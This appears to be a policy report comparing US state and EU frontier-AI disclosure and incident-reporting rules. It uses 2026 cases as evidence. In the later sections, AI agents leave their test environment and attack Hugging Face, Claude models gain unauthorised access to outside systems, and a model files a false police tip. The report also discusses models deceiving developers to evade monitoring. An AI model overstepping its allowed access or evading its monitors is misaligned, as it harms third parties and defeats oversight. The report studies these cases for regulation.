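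Revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build. A new company with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most capable models and still have only the lighter duties. A large company's subsidiary with no sales would have the heavier duties, because the laws combine the revenue of companies under common control. New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

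Enforcement is also weaker for small developers. New York's largest fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but not face those fines.

California's SB 53 says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. But legislators had also raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million in response to its opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis (2025).

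### Other ways to decide who is covered

Each alternative to compute avoids some of these gaps and creates others.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | Cost and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Companies that can afford to comply | Well-funded laboratories with few sales | Cheap, and known every year |
| Measured capability | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that the tests do not reveal | Expensive, and known only once there is a model to test |
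| Number of users | Models on which many people depend | Internal models and dangerous models with few users | Cheap for online services but difficult for open weights, and known only after release |
| Designation by an authority | Unusual cases that a fixed rule misses | Models that officials do not know about | Needs expert staff, and usually comes late |

Bommasani and colleagues advise against general tests of company size because they can miss important AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had few employees compared with large companies in other industries, and DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, built an influential model. A size test can also catch a huge company that is only experimenting with AI.

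Some legislators have based thresholds on the cost of training. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would apply to developers that spend over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million on all their models in a year. The Michigan rule could catch a cheap model from a company with a large research budget. But costs are hard to compare between developers, and as chip prices fell, identical training runs would gradually drop below the threshold.

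Capability is the criterion closest to what legislators care about, but it is difficult to write into a rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model*. That definition keeps up with progress, but a developer cannot be sure before training that its model will meet it, because that depends partly on rivals' models. Someone also has to run the tests, and the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began on 2 August, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

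The EU combines a compute threshold with other tests. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them, to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. Its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it cannot win an exemption by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may consider benchmarks, the amount of data and the number of users, including whether at least 10,000 businesses have registered to use the model. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models it has overlooked. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

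This is close to Bommasani and colleagues' recommendation to use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter. Such a filter suits registration well, because a harmless developer caught by mistake only has to file some facts. A duty to withhold a model is a much heavier burden, so it should depend on what the model can do. California and New York have no equivalent way to add a dangerous small model or exempt a harmless large one.

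### How many models and companies

Estimates of how many models the laws cover vary widely. CSIS counts three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 data from the research group Epoch AI: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It counts about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. But Rijo cites an Epoch AI count from June 2025 of 33 models at or above 10^25, from 12 developers. A model's training compute does not fall over time, so the later total of about 18 must be incomplete or use a narrower selection.

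The count above 10^26 is particularly doubtful. It omits Anthropic's Mythos, although that model's hacking ability led the White House to consider government reviews before release. When developers keep their training compute secret, outsiders can only estimate it or leave the model out. Published figures show at least two companies above the American threshold, and the true number is probably higher. New York's published list of registered companies should soon give a better count, though it will leave out those with lower revenue.

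Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold in the coming months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission's small evaluation unit would then have to divide its attention among many models that are no longer among the most advanced.

### Changing the threshold

As companies spend more on training, a fixed threshold catches more ordinary models. Better methods also let a growing number of dangerous models stay below it, and raising the threshold to exclude the ordinary ones would make this worse. Legislators therefore need a way to change the test itself as well as the number.

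The European Commission can adjust the compute threshold or add benchmarks through a *delegated act*, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole AI Act. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. The Commission had not committed to a revision by April 2026, and Rijo still gave the threshold as 10^25 in October.

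California's process is slower. *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general some power to adjust who was covered, but legislators removed that power. The Department of Technology must now recommend changes to the definitions each year, and only the legislature can adopt them.

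The California Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. New York's office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the 10^26 threshold is in the statute. Starting in 2028, the office must include any proposed changes to the Act in a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders.

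## What developers must disclose, to whom and when

California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and report serious incidents. The states require these disclosures because officials cannot tell how dangerous a company's models are just from knowing that it trains large ones.

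The three laws share much of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template that California and New York had already adopted and Illinois followed closely. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois also copied New York's register of companies but requires yearly renewal.

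In the EU, the AI Act sets general duties, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains how developers can meet them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Developers don't have to sign the Code and can show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

### The safety framework

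The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, which is its standing plan for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including the capability levels that would signal a catastrophic risk, the safeguards applied in response, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights.

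All three states define a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

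California's bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, according to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis, so even a weak plan can meet the requirement. But a company must "comply with" its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague, since "We will test for biological risks before every release" is much easier to break than "we take a risk-based approach to testing".

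New York's law is slightly stricter because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten matters. Most companies will probably write a single document for all states, so readers in California may benefit from New York's wording.

Companies must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. A company could therefore weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the weaker version on 10 March and publish the change on 30 March.

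The EU Code, reproduced on an unofficial website (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), requires more detail but less publicity. In its framework, a signatory must define tiers of risk, say which risks it considers acceptable, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of settling it. The AI Office should therefore have the framework about a week before release. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is "necessary".

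### The report on each new model

In the three states, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller developers need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. Illinois asks for these summaries in a machine-readable format, so researchers could use software to compare many of them.

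The EU's equivalent is a Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. It must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also give all the relevant test results, explain how testers ran and scored each test, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. An official could read the samples to see whether a model that failed a dangerous task was unable to do it or had refused.

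A developer must normally update its Model Reports every six months for its most capable models on the market. It must also update any Model Report if something seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable.

None of these rules gives officials time to object to a release. Developers can publish the American reports on the day of the release. The EU report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

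### Risks from internal use

Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, because a company's most capable model may be one that nobody outside can test. This wording does not require a company to make an assessment, but its framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use, and the company must follow that framework.

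In California, a company can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing. A company that preferred yearly summaries could therefore announce them and leave the state to argue that they were unreasonable. In New York, the state office has to agree to the schedule.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public. Late amendments made them confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

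The Code has no separate filing for internal use. A Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months. But the report is due only when a model goes on the market. The American states may therefore learn more than the EU about a model that stays inside the company, unless the internal use itself counts as placing the model on the market.

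### Incidents

The three states define a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

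Only the deception clause covers warning signs that appear before anyone is harmed. This helps explain why California officials said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold, since there were no reports of death or injury.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident more broadly, to include events that "could have caused harm". These near misses are important to learn from because they can reveal the same faults as disasters. Under the EU Code, a near miss can oblige a developer to reassess its framework and update its Model Report, so the AI Office may learn of it that way.

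The states also ask for much less information. A company gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. All three states' reporting systems also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The EU report must cover the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the corrective measures and the root cause, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes. Signatories must also look for incidents by following news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users a clear way to report problems. The American deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report any.

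The table compares the four sets of rules. The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Duties under the AI Act since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
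| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| What they publish | Framework and a report on each new model | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where necessary |
| What they file | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Same as California | Same, plus the redacted audit report | Full framework, Model Reports and incident reports |
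| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Permitted redactions | In published documents, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Same as California | Same as California | None in the AI Office's copy of a Model Report, unless national security law requires them |
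| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, for large developers | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Authority | Office of Emergency Services; the attorney general enforces | Office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general | AI Office |

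### Fifteen days or 72 hours

California's deadline can fall more than 12 days after New York's, because the two periods may start at different times. Suppose a company finds good evidence on 1 March that a model has been deceiving it in a dangerous way, and confirms this on 11 March. New York's 72 hours run from when the company has reason to believe that an incident has occurred, so that report is due on 4 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. If the company can argue that it discovered the incident only on 11 March, the California report is due on 26 March, 22 days after New York's.

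California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A longer deadline gives engineers time to investigate before lawyers have to describe the incident, but all three states let companies amend a report, so a company could file the basic facts within 72 hours and correct them later.

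Under the EU Code, a developer sends an initial report on an incident, then updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This seems the best design for a common minimum, because officials learn of the incident early and still get an explanation.

All three states require companies to report emergencies within 24 hours, but the report can go to any appropriate authority. A company could call the local police and still have two weeks to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. California's longer deadline will matter less from January 2027, when a company whose models operate in New York will have to tell that state within 72 hours, and New York can pass the report on.

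### A theft of weights

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from the example of the two registers, sells Heron 3 in all three states and in the EU, and has signed the Code. On 7 June 2027, someone uses two employees' passwords to copy the model's weights. On 10 June, Larkfield's security staff work out what happened. Nobody has been hurt, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

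In the three American states, Larkfield does not have to report the theft, because it has not resulted in death or injury. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. The EU Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives Larkfield five days to report it after learning that its model was involved.

Now suppose that on 1 July the thieves use the model to attack a hospital and a patient is injured. Larkfield learns on 3 July that the attackers used its stolen model.

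| Rules | Report due for the theft alone | Report due after the injury |
|---|---|---|
| California | None | 18 July |
| New York | None | 6 July |
| Illinois | None | 6 July, to the agency and the attorney general |
| EU Code | 15 June | Further reports on the known incident |

Officials in New York and Illinois would learn of the theft about a month after it happened, and only because someone got hurt. In that time, they could have warned hospitals and helped to trace the copy.

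SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes property damage or loss. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not expand what the company must report. A protected employee could still tell the attorney general about the theft if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that Larkfield's activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

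Larkfield might also have broken the law if its framework promised security measures that it hadn't put in place. The attorney general could seek a fine after discovering this, but Larkfield wouldn't have to report it to anyone.

A common minimum standard should require developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights confidentially, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such thefts should be rare enough that reporting them would not burden companies or officials. No authority can recall stolen copies, so the main benefit of a reporting rule is early warning.

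### The case against publication

Even some people who are wary of heavier regulation support disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Deciding how much to put on a public website is harder.

Publishing some information would help attackers. If Larkfield published a test showing that its safeguards missed dangerous requests in certain languages, anyone who wanted to misuse Heron 3 would know which languages to try. California's legislators exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests for a similar reason. They found that releasing the contents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

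Companies also worry about trade secrets. The American reports contain little that would help a rival build a model, but a rival would learn a lot from an EU Model Report, which covers training methods, new techniques and development plans.

*Redaction*, blacking out the sensitive parts of a document, deals with some of these problems. In the three states, a company must describe what it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. But the company decides what to remove, and none of the three laws automatically gives state officials the unredacted framework. In Illinois, an outside auditor will see the full documents, but the state's copy of the audit report can be redacted, so a private auditor could know more about a company's safety than the government does.

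New York could narrow this gap by regulation. The New York State Senate text lets the state office consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks and, after an incident, further information.

A better approach is to give different readers different amounts of detail. For Heron 3, the public could learn that the model is good at breaking into computer networks and that Larkfield has added safeguards. Regulators and auditors could see that it broke into 14 of 20 practice networks and how the testers measured this. Only a few officials with a reason to know would see the method that defeated the safeguards.

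However, unredacted reports would attract spies even more than a register would. California limits access to internal-use reports to staff with a "specific need to know", and the EU Code lets the AI Office specify a secure channel for Model Reports. Governments could also leave the most sensitive material with the company. Illinois lets a company require its auditors to read documents on its premises, without taking notes or copies, and officials could work under the same conditions. But they would then find it harder to compare companies or check a claim months later.

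Secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment and delays what the public learns. California will publish only an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Because so few companies build frontier models, readers may guess which one had an incident, and officials may respond by leaving out the useful details.

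Companies may also report less if they expect a report to be used against them. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal compares this with European data-breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty. The firm adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

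### Sharing between authorities

A confidential report does little to help other countries if the authority that receives it cannot share it. New York's office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include other states and perhaps foreign governments. California may send incident reports to its own legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Illinois has a similar list. Neither list clearly includes foreign regulators, so if California received the first warning of a dangerous fault, it might have to rely on the federal government to alert Europe.

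The recipient also has to keep the report confidential. New York exempts any report it passes to another government body from the state's public records law, but that exemption would not bind a foreign government. A common minimum would need an agreement that each authority protects a report at least as well as the sender does. It would also need named contacts and a secure channel, which governments should set up before an emergency.

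Zacherl publishes the text alongside a related recommendation from the chairs of the EU's safety chapter. They noted that the AI Office would receive unique information about how companies manage risk, and urged it to work closely with other jurisdictions while respecting trade secrets and security.

In November 2025 the European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents (MLex, 2025), and other authorities could adopt parts of it. The American states can already reduce duplication by accepting compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as their own. New York would still require a copy of every report, which is sensible because the state might not otherwise learn of incidents that affected its residents. Countries could recognise one another's reporting rules on the same terms.

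### The cryptographic findings of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI provided the best recent case for confidential disclosure when they found weaknesses in *cryptography*, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. They told the US government, then said in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

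Publishing immediately could have been dangerous, because banks and software companies can take years to replace a cryptographic method, and an attacker who knew of a weakness could exploit it in the meantime. For this reason, security researchers often first tell the people who can fix a flaw and publish the details later.

None of the four kinds of disclosure clearly covers such a discovery. It is not an incident, because nobody has suffered harm. A company might mention it in a summary of risks from internal use, but only if it had judged the discovery a catastrophic risk. The companies' decision to come forward therefore supports adding a duty to report confidentially any discovery that could break widely used security systems.

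Deciding whom to tell is harder. According to a New York Times report relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The agency protects American government systems, but it also spies on foreign ones, so it may have reason to keep a weakness secret. Banks and hospitals abroad may rely on the same cryptography and need to fix it too.

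In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She warned that nobody can assume discoveries of weaknesses will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a rival might soon find the same weakness, keeping it secret leaves everyone who hasn't heard about it exposed. A common rule could let the first authority to learn of a weakness keep the details confidential, but require it to warn its counterparts by a fixed date so they can start replacing the vulnerable systems.

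## Whether disclosures can be trusted

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so outsiders have had almost a year of mandatory disclosures to examine. They can read what each developer promises but have much less evidence of whether it keeps those promises. Some of the best evidence comes from two incidents in July 2026 that the developers were slow to notice.

### What the documents show

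*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had quantified how much risk it would accept. The criteria are stricter than SB 53, which was not yet in force, so a low score does not mean that a company broke the law.

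The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of facts, including training data and a model's effects on its users. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed the questions and the mix of companies, so part of the fall may not reflect a change in the companies' behaviour.

These studies grade what companies write, and a company can raise its grade by writing a better document. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly finds that SB 53 makes companies disclose their intentions, when managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* asks whether the reports will contain meaningful information or become boilerplate.

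Publishing safety policies does let outsiders notice when a company changes them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

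Proving that a company broke a promise is harder. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). OpenAI denied the violation. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for a model this good at hacking. OpenAI read the framework as requiring them only if the model could also work independently for long periods. A company that writes its own rules loosely can later choose the reading that suits it, and a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the stricter reading is correct.

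California is still building its capacity to check what companies disclose. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who wrote their November 2026 review mainly to guide the officials who implement SB 53, say the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations able to test a company's claims. They also list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California is making. SB 53 follows their principle of "trust but verify", but so far California has relied much more on trust than on verification.

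Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that, without systematic checks, officials would learn of violations from the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. In 2026, victims were another source.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then published an account on 16 July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. The FBI already knew by then, according to Reuters reporting in Insurance Journal's *Alabama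 AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

OpenAI went public within days of learning of the attack. The worse failure was that it had not noticed the attack itself. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs for several weeks that its agents had left their test environment.

California officials said that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. The law excludes safety evaluations only in its clause on models that deceive their developers, and only if the tests are designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion in citing it as one reason that no report was required. If the agents deceived their monitors in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, the state could have argued that OpenAI had to report.

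States had no report to work from, so they used their general powers. Fifteen of them jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August, which its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

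Bonta also had a power over OpenAI that the state lacks over most developers, because OpenAI signed a binding agreement when it restructured in 2025. Its security commitments included an internal committee to review each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays this from Politico.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, although it told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right, OpenAI's public statements covered at most about a third of the cases. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the undisclosed cases involved access to personal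 information.

OpenAI and the state may define a loss of control differently, and many of the 80 incidents may have been trivial. Outsiders cannot tell because, according to Bonta, OpenAI refused to give detailed information on all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying it instead received "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A subpoena is a much stronger tool than SB 53's reporting duty, yet it had not produced a full list of incidents after 47 days.

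OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

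California's two main claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither depends on SB 53's definition of an incident. The civil penalties look small. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. A court might count differently, such as by the number of customers misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could cost far more. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but only if the state shows that OpenAI broke that law.

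### The false police tip

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

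Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes the force's anger at hearing so late. Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip, which took more than two months, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic then told the police within 19 days.

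Anthropic published its account on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It had notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned the details of the Philadelphia case because the police described it themselves.

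| | Break-in at Hugging Face | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 2026, over about two and a half days | 18 July 2026 |
| When the company knew | Days later, from Hugging Face | More than two months later |
| When authorities knew | The FBI knew before OpenAI did; OpenAI later contacted law enforcement and the EU | 7 October |
| When the public knew | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | 9 October |
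| Did SB 53 require a report? | No, according to state officials | Apparently not, since nobody was hurt |

Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models, so this one may not have counted as a frontier model under SB 53. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident, so if the same two events happened in 2027, the companies would probably not have to report them there either.

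The false tip did little damage, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but it shows how long a company can miss such an event even when it is looking for them. Anthropic's earlier searches show the same thing. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. These included a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how it then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

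That search was very large, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its own mistake. But Anthropic's model did the reviewing, and Anthropic decided what counted as serious. Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it was preparing to show its records to an outside organization, METR, which had not yet begun to read them.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have outside audits. An auditor can read the full documents and compare what a company did with what it promised in its framework. If Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier examples, promised to test Heron 3 for biological risks before release, an auditor could ask for the dated results. A vague promise would give the auditor little to check, so required audits work best alongside minimum standards for frameworks.

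An auditor hired by the company it audits also has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a small auditing firm has only four clients, all AI companies, that each pay it $3 million a year. One harsh report could cost it a quarter of its income, and the other three clients would notice. The companies in the White House accord will create this conflict by choosing and paying their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers, but developers would still hire them.

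*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a remedy for false reporting. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

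Illinois or a common minimum standard could adopt most of this design. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its AI office once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A state could use a similar charge to pay auditors, and assign them itself. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy. An engineer can put a second instrument in a chimney, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model's safeguards are adequate, so two honest auditors might disagree.

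There are also few qualified auditors. Since the Carnegie review, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field and do not show bias, but they mean that a strict rule against auditors with recent ties to a developer could exclude many of the people who know enough to do the job.

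### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

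On 16 November, OpenAI announced four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mills points out that California sued OpenAI the same day. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Assessors like these can find things that an annual audit would miss, because an auditor who arrives a year later sees mainly what the company kept. The assessors can watch a test while it runs, ask an engineer about an odd result the same afternoon, and notice that a set of records is missing.

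METR has less authority than a bank examiner, who works for the government, has a legal right to see the books and can trigger penalties. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines. The agreed scope can leave out the most worrying project, a delay can last until after a release, and even a narrow redaction can hide the one result that would have alarmed people.

A law could fix some of this without replacing the assessors. It could bar companies from ending an assessor's access in retaliation for a critical report, require them to log every redaction and delay, and let a regulator read the unredacted report. The public would still see only part of it.

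### Employees and false statements

Employees can reveal what a company knows and hides. In SB 53, California's legislators called whistleblower protections a key instrument for transparency (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Under the law, companies must provide confidential internal channels for safety concerns and may not retaliate. But it does not protect contractors, who may do much of AI companies' testing. CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act is one of the few frameworks with no whistleblower protection, although general employment law may help some people there.

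Whistleblower protections don't help when no employee knows the facts. OpenAI says its staff did not realise that its agents were attacking Hugging Face until Hugging Face told them, so none of them could have leaked it earlier. An employee might have given a valuable warning that the test environment was weak, but would have had to argue that a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone posed a specific and substantial danger to the public.

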